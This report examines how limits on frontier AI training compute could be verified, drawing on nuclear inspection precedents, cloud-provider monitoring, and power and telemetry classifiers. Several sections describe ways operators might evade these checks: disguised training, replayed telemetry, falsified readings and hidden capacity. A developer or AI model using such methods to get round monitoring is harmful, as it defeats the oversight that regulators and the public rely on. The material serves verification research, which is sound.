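Replacing peer review of audit firms with PCAOB inspections did not clearly give the public better information. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in 2005 that firms gained clients after clean peer reviews and lost them after bad ones. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found no comparable response to the PCAOB's inspection reports. They suggest that the reports give clients too little information. The board gives no overall grade, and it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within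 a year.

Client reactions, however, do not directly measure how well the firms do their work. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that admitted the PCAOB's inspectors with those in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Inspection seems to have improved conduct even though clients learned little from the published results. A compute verifier could likewise deter breaches while its confidential findings do little to reassure rivals.

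### Neighbours with a second inspector

Argentina and Brazil both built up nuclear programmes that worried other countries, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they agreed to inspect each other in 1991. Their joint agency, ABACC, sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. Under a second agreement signed that year, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects and draws its own conclusions.

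A system run only by Argentina and Brazil could not have reassured other countries. Each government might have tolerated the other's secret work in return for the same favour, and outsiders would have had no way to tell. The IAEA addresses that concern, while ABACC gives each neighbour direct knowledge of the other's programme. The arrangement is a precedent for adding an outside verifier while keeping the rivals' own inspectors.

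Outside verification did not remove the problem of secrecy. In 2004 Brazil quarrelled with the IAEA over screens that hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant. Brazil said the screens protected its technology, and the two sides agreed on a compromise that left the machines partly hidden. AI developers with valuable methods to protect would probably bargain in the same way.

### Two rivals and no referee

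New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had no outside verifier. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The two countries exchanged data twice a year, notified each other of movements, monitored each other by satellite, and could each make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design.

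The two rivals could monitor each other without an outside verifier because few of the six conditions applied. Missile silos and submarines are hard to hide, and both governments could afford to look for them. The covers protected the most sensitive secrets. Most importantly, a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war between countries with such large arsenals, so either side had time to discover a breach and respond.

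The New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia showed that mutual checks last only as long as both sides allow them. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An international inspectorate would also have needed Russia's permission, so making the inspectors independent would not have been enough to keep inspections going.

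A compute agreement between the United States and China would have some of the same strengths, because it would have two main parties, both rich and well supplied with satellites. But outside observers can learn much less from a data centre than from a missile silo, and if a single training run could produce a decisive advantage, neither side could count on having time to respond.

### The calls to slow down

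Demand for assurance of this kind grew quickly in 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. In the full text, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

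Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Some signatories sounded more willing to cooperate if others did. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination", and his colleague Geoff Penington expected antitrust problems. A rough count that thezvi quotes put the signatories at about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though they included many of the best-known names.

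*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes a three-step plan. First, developers would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which Amodei considers the key to verifying any promise about pace. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Holland & Knight list training compute among the things that companies might jointly limit under the second step.

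Amodei wanted coordination among companies to run alongside legislation because passing laws takes time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expected voluntary standard-setting to work better with evaluators permanently in place. By November he was giving legislation a larger role. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits for AI systems that improve themselves. Legal limits would avoid much of the antitrust problem and also bind developers that never volunteered.

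### Washington and Beijing

Governments have moved more slowly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After their May summit in Beijing, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result, but the US at first issued no matching statement (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). At their September meeting in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

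The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described the outcome in general terms. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency on Xi's wish to keep AI under human control.

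The published terms include no monitoring method. They also concern how armed forces use AI, and counting chips would reveal very little about whether a human approved an attack. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. So far, the United States has limited Chinese compute by controlling supply, and the two countries have not agreed on any limit that a verifier could check.

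Researchers from both sides are preparing for one. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the summit, discusses how the two countries could turn shared goals into specific claims and check them through oversight, technical proofs or the computing infrastructure. According to the paper, these methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

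### The case against slowing down

Many people think even a verifiable slowdown would be a mistake. Amodei proposed a slower pace, but he calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because of the benefits he expects in medicine and elsewhere. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly.

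Others suspect the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of firms that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, who objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a limit on progress protects whoever is ahead when it begins. The limit would still be unfair to newcomers even if an honest verifier showed that the leaders were obeying it.

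Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers won't buy dangerous products. Clubic also reports the view of David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, that agreements to prevent a catastrophe are good for competition. Zuckerberg's argument works best when the customer is the one who gets hurt, but the attack on Hugging Face did not come from a product it had bought.

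Tim Fist, Saif Khan and their co-authors wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They are unsure that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the risk of badly designed regulation, but they support research on verification so that parties who distrust each other could make an agreement if they came to need one. The research doesn't commit anyone to a slowdown, though a working verification method would make bad limits as enforceable as good ones.

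People also disagree about whether the United States needs China's agreement to slow down. In *America First*, mtslive contends that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether that country could therefore slow down by itself. Axios reports that American developers and policymakers fear Chinese models are closing the gap. If the American lead is large, a national inspectorate with legal powers could check the frontier developers without anyone first having to negotiate access to Chinese data centres.

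## What can compute providers see and stop, and can they be the verifier?

Cloud companies already hold much of the evidence an inspectorate would need to check American developers. They meter the chips they rent out because they charge for the time, and they also control the buildings, networks and customer accounts. But they would have conflicts of interest as verifiers, because several of them invest in the developers they would be checking and some compete with them.

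### Whose chips are they?

Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls companies of this size hyperscalers. Epoch measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could, on paper, do as many 8-bit operations per second. Its data miss some owners, and chips that match on paper can perform differently on a real job.

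The owners do not use all of these chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using for research, training and inference, whoever owned it.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
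| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent's (Google) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent's (Meta) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its parent's (SpaceX) |

By the middle estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic were renting about 2.9 million of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents in the table. The other three developers ran mostly on chips owned by their own corporate groups. Provider reports would therefore come from an outside supplier for roughly half of this compute and from the developer's own parent for the rest.

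The split is not stable. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI division. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's TPUs in 2026, and that OpenAI was reportedly interested in owning chips too. If they follow through, the share of compute that an outside supplier can report on will shrink.

Even a developer that rents all its compute may have no single supplier that sees all of its use. Anthropic added SpaceX and CoreWeave to its suppliers in 2026. CoreWeave is the largest of dozens of "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that concentrate on AI. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, so the company that bills a developer may not be the one running the data center.

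Outsiders struggle to measure a company's compute without its suppliers' records, as Epoch AI found when it tried to estimate Anthropic's. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Press reports of cloud spending suggested a much lower ratio, with Anthropic paying $6.8 billion in 2025 and OpenAI $16.3 billion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) offers several possible explanations for the gap, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, and warns that a competitor's estimate may be biased. Anthropic's suppliers could settle most of the question by adding up their invoices.

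### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues write that a compute provider can support regulation as a securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They compare the role to that of airlines, which must check passengers' identities, and banks, which must watch for money laundering.

As a securer, a compute provider protects the data centre and its network to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Customers share this responsibility because they control their own passwords and staff. Heim and colleagues think that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not government-backed hackers.

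A record keeper logs who used which chips and when. This requires no judgement about the customer, and providers already do it for billing. If a model later caused an accident, investigators could use the records to find out who had trained it.

A verifier compares what a customer has declared with what the provider can observe. If a customer says it did several small training runs but the usage pattern looks like one large run, the provider would flag the mismatch, ask for an explanation and, if necessary, tell the regulator. Heim and colleagues think occasional spot checks may be enough for low-risk customers.

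An enforcer restricts access to chips. It could withhold a large cluster until the customer proves that it has notified the government of a training run, or it could slow or stop a suspicious job or close the account. Providers can easily close accounts, but without looking at the customer's code, they cannot single out one forbidden model and leave the customer's other work alone.

Heim and colleagues want to keep verification and enforcement separate. A government may order a cut-off for its own reasons, such as intelligence reports, and when a provider finds a violation, the government may prefer another response, such as a fine. Separating the two also limits the harm a biased provider can do.

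### What a provider already knows

Heim and colleagues studied what providers collect by reading the privacy policies of large and small companies and interviewing six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarizes their findings.

| Kind of information | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, addresses, payment cards, IP addresses | Yes | Often |
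| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Whole cluster | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably by running slower |
| Single machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | To some extent, probably by running slower |
| The job itself | Code, training data, settings | No | The provider does not see it |

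Billing records are the most reliable of these because the customer plays no part in measuring usage, so they are the best basis for the upper bound Cedar could put on the size of Alder's largest run.

The other technical records help show what the chips were doing. Traffic between two machines suggests that they were working on the same job. If two groups of a customer's chips had no connection between them, the customer probably did not combine them in one training run. Power draw is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to useful work. Some providers already study such data to improve their services, and Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research on it.

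A provider could see a customer keep 20,000 chips busy for two months and still not know whether the resulting model translates languages or designs proteins. Cloud companies deliberately prevent themselves from inspecting customers' code and data, because customers would not otherwise trust them with it. Heim and colleagues consider direct access unacceptable, but hope that "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip to prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest, could eventually provide some of the missing information.

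### Checking who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where they make it harder to open an account under a false name. Heim and colleagues propose something similar for large compute customers. They describe the ingredients more than a fixed procedure, but a full check would go roughly like this:

1. The provider lists the clusters it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, and applies the full check only to customers who want one. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy tens of thousands of H100s for about three months, so most customers fall far below the line.
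2. It collects the organisation's legal name, tax number and bank details, and identity documents for the people who will control the account.
3. It finds the beneficial owner, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls the organisation. If Alder applied through a new subsidiary with a different name, this step should lead back to Alder.
4. It compares all these names with official lists of restricted parties, such as the US Commerce Department's Entity List.
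5. It asks what the customer will use the chips for. If the law requires advance notice of a large training run, it asks for proof that the customer has given it.
6. For a risky customer it digs deeper. Banks call this enhanced due diligence, and it can include paying for an intelligence report on the owners.
7. Once the customer has access, the provider watches for signs that contradict the application, such as logins from an unexpected country or far heavier use than the customer described.

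Heim and colleagues judge such checks feasible, with some reservations. Customers can fake much of the basic information, and detecting a rich organisation that is determined to hide may require the more expensive investigation in the sixth step. The rules would also have to comply with privacy laws, which differ between countries, and would work best if countries adopted similar rules.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are most useful against front companies and customers who spread their work over several accounts. They do little to enforce a limit on the best-known developers. Microsoft already knows that it is renting chips to OpenAI, but a provider has to look at the work itself to tell whether a particular training run is too large.

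### Telling training from other work

Most AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Companies use some of it to recommend videos or choose advertisements. A provider looking for large training runs can ignore nearly all of its customers because they rent too few chips, but it still has to distinguish training from inference among the remaining customers.

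Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to stand out. It would keep tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant level of activity, the chips would exchange data in regular patterns, and the cluster would have little contact with the internet. Inference for the public looks different because users send requests at all hours.

The provider could turn these differences into a test by recording readings from known jobs on each type of cluster, then using them to set thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It would then ask customers to declare what each large job is, run the test on the job's readings, and have staff follow up when the result is unclear or doesn't match the declaration.

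In early tests, classifiers trained on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre were 95% accurate at telling apart ten kinds of AI model. Heim and colleagues doubted that a commercial provider would do as well, since researchers had run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on only a few types of hardware. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

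Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the most thorough test on data a provider could easily collect, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine readings a second that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals a customer's code or data. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine types of chip. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training a model.

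The classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Most of the runs in the test were training, but undeclared training ought to be rare in a real data centre, so false alarms would matter more there. If a provider checked 10,000 jobs and 100 were undeclared training, the same rates would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 300 legitimate jobs, so three flags out of four would be false. The classifier could still help a provider decide which jobs to investigate, but a flag would be weak evidence of a breach. Rahman and Tajdari point out that users of the classifier can adjust its threshold, and that a regulator would probably accept more false alarms than a provider with customers to keep.

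The researchers also spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier with disguised training. When trained on other disguises and tested on one it had not seen, the classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against an evader who had studied the classifier's inner workings. A provider therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret, though secrecy makes it harder for a customer to contest an accusation.

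Jobs that used several chips at once were the hardest to disguise, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of them. That is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips. But the largest jobs in the study used eight chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier run needs, and no customer had billions of dollars at stake.

### Investor, supplier and rival

Google sells computing to Anthropic, owns part of the company, and competes with it through DeepMind. Amazon also invests in Anthropic and sells it computing, and has a smaller AI division of its own. Microsoft has had a similar relationship with OpenAI.

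Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff examined these three partnerships in a January 2025 report. They found that the cloud companies had received significant shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The staff also warned that the cloud companies could obtain sensitive technical and business information about the developers that others would not have.

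Parts of these deals have since changed. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated theirs in April 2026, for example, and OpenAI no longer gets a share of the revenue when Microsoft sells access to its models. But providers still have a conflict of interest, because they earn money from the use they would have to report. OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 went to a handful of companies. A provider that reported a breach could lose years of income if the authorities stopped the work, and a small one might not survive. In 2024 CoreWeave earned 62% of its revenue from a single customer, Microsoft.

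Some providers have a second source of income to protect, from selling access to AI developers' models. Anthropic reportedly shares about half of its gross margin on these sales with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which came to about $360 million in 2025. A limit on training could delay the next model and the income they would earn from selling it.

Providers also have incentives to be too strict. DeepMind cannot use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic. If Google suspended one of Anthropic's training runs over a suspected breach, it would slow a competitor and could also use the idle chips for its own models. Even a mistaken suspension might delay a rival's model by weeks. SpaceX is in the same position now that it rents to Anthropic.

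A regulator can correct for a verifier whose bias always runs in the same direction. Google's bias would be harder to correct for. As an investor in Anthropic, Google would lose money if it were too strict, but as a competitor it would lose ground if it were too lenient. The regulator could not be sure which motive was stronger at any given time.

In a brief discussion of competition, Heim and colleagues expect oversight to have a limited effect because it would touch only the providers and customers with very large workloads. That is reassuring for the cloud market as a whole, but these few companies are racing one another to build frontier models, so the conflicts of interest are concentrated among the companies involved in the oversight.

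The conflicts damage some kinds of evidence more than others. If Cedar understated Alder's chip-hours, its report would not match the invoices. Alder, its accountants and the tax authorities all have copies of those invoices or figures that depend on them, so Cedar would have to collude with Alder and keep two sets of books. Classification leaves much more room for bias. Someone at Cedar decides where to set the threshold, which flags to follow up and whether the customer's explanation is good enough, and nobody outside would notice if that person were always a little more lenient with Cedar's partners.

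### Can rules make a provider trustworthy?

Banks have the same conflict of interest, and governments rely on them anyway. A bank profits from its customers' deposits but must report suspicious ones or face heavy penalties. If compute providers had a legal duty to report, they would no longer choose whom to report, and they could tell an angry customer that they had no option.

Legal duties do not guarantee compliance, however. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion after its American business left some $18 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years. The bank had kept its compliance budget down while its business grew. Even a large, closely supervised company can therefore neglect monitoring for years when neglect is cheaper. Governments can eventually make neglect expensive, but a training run may be over long before a prosecution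 begins.

A second safeguard is to separate the staff who check customers from those who sell to them or build rival models. Under a similar rule in American telecommunications law, a phone company that receives another carrier's confidential information in order to serve it may not use that information for its own marketing. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that its retail business would stop using private data about the independent sellers on its website, and accepted a trustee to monitor the promise. A cloud company could likewise forbid its compliance staff to pass a customer's usage records to its own AI researchers. The compliance staff would still depend on the same chief executive for their budget and promotions, so separation would do more to protect customers' secrets than to prevent lenient checks.

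Collecting less data would leave less to misuse. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers give regulators high-level usage figures on request and hold back detailed records unless an investigation or court case needs them. Classifiers like Rahman and Tajdari's fit this approach because they do not access the customer's code. But the date and size of a training run can themselves be valuable secrets, and a provider knows both as soon as it rents out the cluster. And a regulator that receives only a provider's verdict cannot check how the provider reached it. The regulator would do better to receive the billing records, which are simple, and request the technical readings when a case is disputed.

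None of these measures works well unless somebody checks the provider. An outside auditor could compare the number of chips Cedar bought with the number it reports, match its usage reports to its invoices, and rerun the classifier on a random sample of jobs Cedar had cleared. American banks must already have their anti-money-laundering programmes independently tested. The provider would then do the daily work, and the third party would need to examine only a sample of it.

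Heim and colleagues would let providers cut off customers who break the government's rules or the provider's own terms of service on AI safety. That gives too much discretion to a provider whose own models compete with its customers'. It would be safer to let the provider, which can stop a job faster than anyone else, pause it for a short, fixed time under published criteria. An authority with no stake in the outcome would decide whether to extend the pause.

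### Where a third party has to take over

For rented chips, a provider is the right body to check identities, keep usage records, give a first opinion on what a job is, and carry out an order to stop it. It already has the data and the staff. An inspectorate doing the same work would be slower and need to hold far more confidential information.

A compute provider should not make the final decision on whether a customer broke a limit. That decision requires adding up the customer's use across providers, and no provider can see the others' records. Competing cloud providers should not share these records either, because they reveal information about customers and prices. A third party has to combine them. It also has to audit the providers and settle disputes in which a provider accuses a rival or clears a company it partly owns.

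When a developer runs its own chips, the provider's report is a self-report, so the third party has more to do. Separating the compliance staff from other staff does not solve this problem, because both groups work for the developer.

The technical readings also lose much of their value when an operator controls the hardware and all the software on it. Rahman and Tajdari explain that a customer who rents chips cannot easily change the readings its provider takes, but such an operator could make them up. To monitor an operator, they say, their method would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, sign them before they leave the machine, and run the monitoring software only in its approved form. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, add that an operator could record the readings from a permitted job and play them back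 while running a hidden one.

Their alternative is a measuring device owned by the auditor. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier used only the current to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart, with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. They then disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28% to 69%. When tested on each disguise after training on the other three, a classifier caught three of the four at least 99% of the time and the remaining one between 48% and 88% of the time. An extra rule made for that disguise raised its detection rate to at least 98%.

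The classifier performed worse when other researchers tested it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that the version Gargiulo and Kulp had hardened against disguises, at its default setting, flagged every recording of declared prefill as training. Prefill is the stage of ordinary inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, so an honest company would have triggered false alarms constantly. A classifier's high accuracy figure holds only for work that resembles the examples it learned from. The paper's own method needs no examples of training workloads because it compares the current with recordings of the job that the operator declared.

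Probes on every chip would require a permanent on-site auditor and many clamps. A power meter on the whole data centre would be far simpler. Training on many chips alternates between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute samples, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of samples. At that rate, an honest data centre would set it off about three times a day, so they combined the samples over a whole day, which cut false alarms to about one or two in every thousand runs. The best disguise they found still escaped detection after a day in 13% of cases, but in a small experiment, training an equally good model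 with that disguise took 93% more compute.

All the power data in these detection tests were simulated, because companies do not share measurements of whole data centres. Kimpson and colleagues also stress that the meter detects a regular rhythm, not training itself. Large batches of inference can have a similar rhythm. Batteries that smooth a building's power draw can flatten the rhythm, and the owner may have installed them to protect the electricity grid. The meter is most useful under a pause, when any large training run would be a breach. Under a cap, some training is legal, and the meter cannot reliably measure the size of a run. If the meter raised an alarm at a developer's own data centre, an inspector would still have to go in and compare the developer's records with its chips.

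## How can an outsider check a declared amount of compute?

An inspector who enters a developer's data centre can estimate the size of a training run either from the chips or from the finished model. The two estimates rely on different records, so a developer that falsifies one set must also falsify the other to match.

### Working forward from the chips

The compute in a training run is the product of four numbers:

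compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second its maker says it can perform. Utilisation is the share of that peak a run achieves. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, close to an H100's, performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would take 145 days.

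The inspector can count the chips, look up their peak speed, and check the running time against invoices or electricity bills. Utilisation is harder to check because it depends on how well the software keeps the chips busy. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on H100s, so 40% is a fair assumption for a well-run frontier project. Across all kinds of AI work, however, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from below 1% to around 90%. In 145 days, the 20,000 chips would perform 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation, which is under a cap of 10^26, and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%, which is over it.

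*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, shows how much the assumed utilisation rate can matter. The models' developers declared their training compute using the EU's version of the formula. For the larger model, they used utilisation rates measured on a smaller one and got 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times what they would have got by assuming 30%. The difference had no legal effect, because even at 100% utilisation their chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 operations, far below the EU's threshold of 10^25. An inspector can also assume 100% utilisation when checking any developer well below a limit, but this doesn't work for one close to it. At 100% utilisation, the 20,000 chips in the example could have performed 2.5 × 10^26 operations.

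Advertised peak speeds also need checking. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested chips in two American supercomputers on a simple multiplication task, and the best sustained speeds were 90% and 65% of the advertised peak. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing chips with known reference chips, partly because a chipmaker might collude with an operator from its own country.

### Working back from the model

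For a dense model, which uses all its parameters (another name for weights) on every piece of text, the estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) notes that actual compute varies with how programmers implement the training, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 8 operations. At six operations, a model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after training on 16.7 trillion tokens.

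Meta published enough about the largest Llama 3.1 model to try both methods. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported 30.8 million H100-hours, which come to between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 38–43% utilisation. The estimate from chip-hours is 10% to 25% higher. Crashes and later rounds of training could explain the gap, but an inspector would want to see records of them.

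If the estimate from the chips is much higher than the estimate from the model, the chips did work that the estimate from the model doesn't include, which could be failed attempts or a second, undeclared job. If the estimate from the model is higher, the developer may have left out some of its chips, or the formula may not fit. For example, a "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters on each token. If it uses a tenth of them, putting the full number into the formula overstates the compute about tenfold. The number of tokens must also include repeats, since training on the same text twice takes twice the compute.

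### What counts as one run?

Two people with perfect measurements could still disagree about the total if they counted different computations. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes counting every computation that could have changed the finished model, including data preparation and fine-tuning (extra training after the main run). If an earlier model wrote some of the training data, the compute used to produce that model counts too, unless a person significantly changed the data before it was used for training.

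Suppose Alder uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate practice problems with an old model and 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a new model on them. Alder is below the 10^26 limit under a narrow definition that counts only the new model's training. It is over the limit under a broad definition that also counts generating the problems, even without the compute used to train the old model. The rule has to specify which definition applies, because an inspection can't settle that.

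### Balancing the books

A limit applies to every run, including those a developer doesn't mention. Heim and colleagues used the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer had used. Baker and colleagues use it for a comparison between the compute available and the compute that declared jobs explain:

unexplained remainder = capacity − verified declared use

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it did not carry out a forbidden run by comparing its verified jobs with the full capacity of its data centres. If the jobs account for all of that capacity, and none of them was part of a forbidden run, no capacity was left for one. The proof covers only chips in the inventory, which may be incomplete.

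*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an outsider could check a declared amount of compute. The verifier first locates the chips and excludes those that could not contribute to a large run. Operators keep a registry of what the remaining chips do. The verifier checks the registry, for instance by having a data centre that both sides trust rerun some of the jobs. The operator then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

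A small unexplained percentage can be a large amount of compute. With 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, capacity is about 10^26 FLOP a month at 40% utilisation. If a verifier can explain 95% of that, the remaining 5 × 10^24 FLOP a month is enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in two months. The same percentage is more compute in a larger fleet. With OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents, 5% would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. To rule out a hidden run of that size over a whole year, a verifier would have to explain more than 99.5% of OpenAI's capacity.

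Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. If a cheater can use only the unexplained 5% of its chips, the run takes only 20 times as long as it would on all of them. But unexplained time is less dangerous when it consists of short gaps on scattered machines, because large training runs work best on many closely connected chips. A verifier should therefore check when and where the unexplained hours occurred, as well as how many there were.

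China already collects figures on computing capacity. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators there report it every quarter, inspectors visit a random sample of at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters. The system was built to measure how much compute each region has. It would give a verifier a starting total, but no list of jobs to subtract from it.

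### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation. They take the plutonium that entered a plant, subtract what left and what is still there, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because some plutonium sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. A large reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so an error of 1% is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

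The agency therefore supplements its calculations with seals, cameras and inspectors, and it accepts some risk of failure. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites a target of about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid, but their use cannot be measured after the fact. Missing plutonium still exists and may be found later, while an unused chip-hour is gone for good. An inspector who arrives in December therefore has to rely on records made in June to learn what the chips did that month.

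### Honest errors

Baker and colleagues' simplest method converts each declared job into chip-hours at an assumed utilisation rate, then compares the total with the hours the chips were active. Suppose Alder's declared run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP achieved 35% utilisation and took 48 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 45%, it will expect 37 million chip-hours, and the other 11 million will look suspicious even though Alder used them for the declared run. If the verifier assumes 35% and Alder secretly achieves 45%, Alder will have 11 million chip-hours left over, enough for a hidden run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

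Baker and colleagues prefer to assume a high rate, so that nobody can hide work by being unexpectedly efficient. To avoid accusing honest operators, they would use a rate that operators can achieve in practice and help the slower ones reach it. Helping them would be politically difficult, because it means giving technology to a rival.
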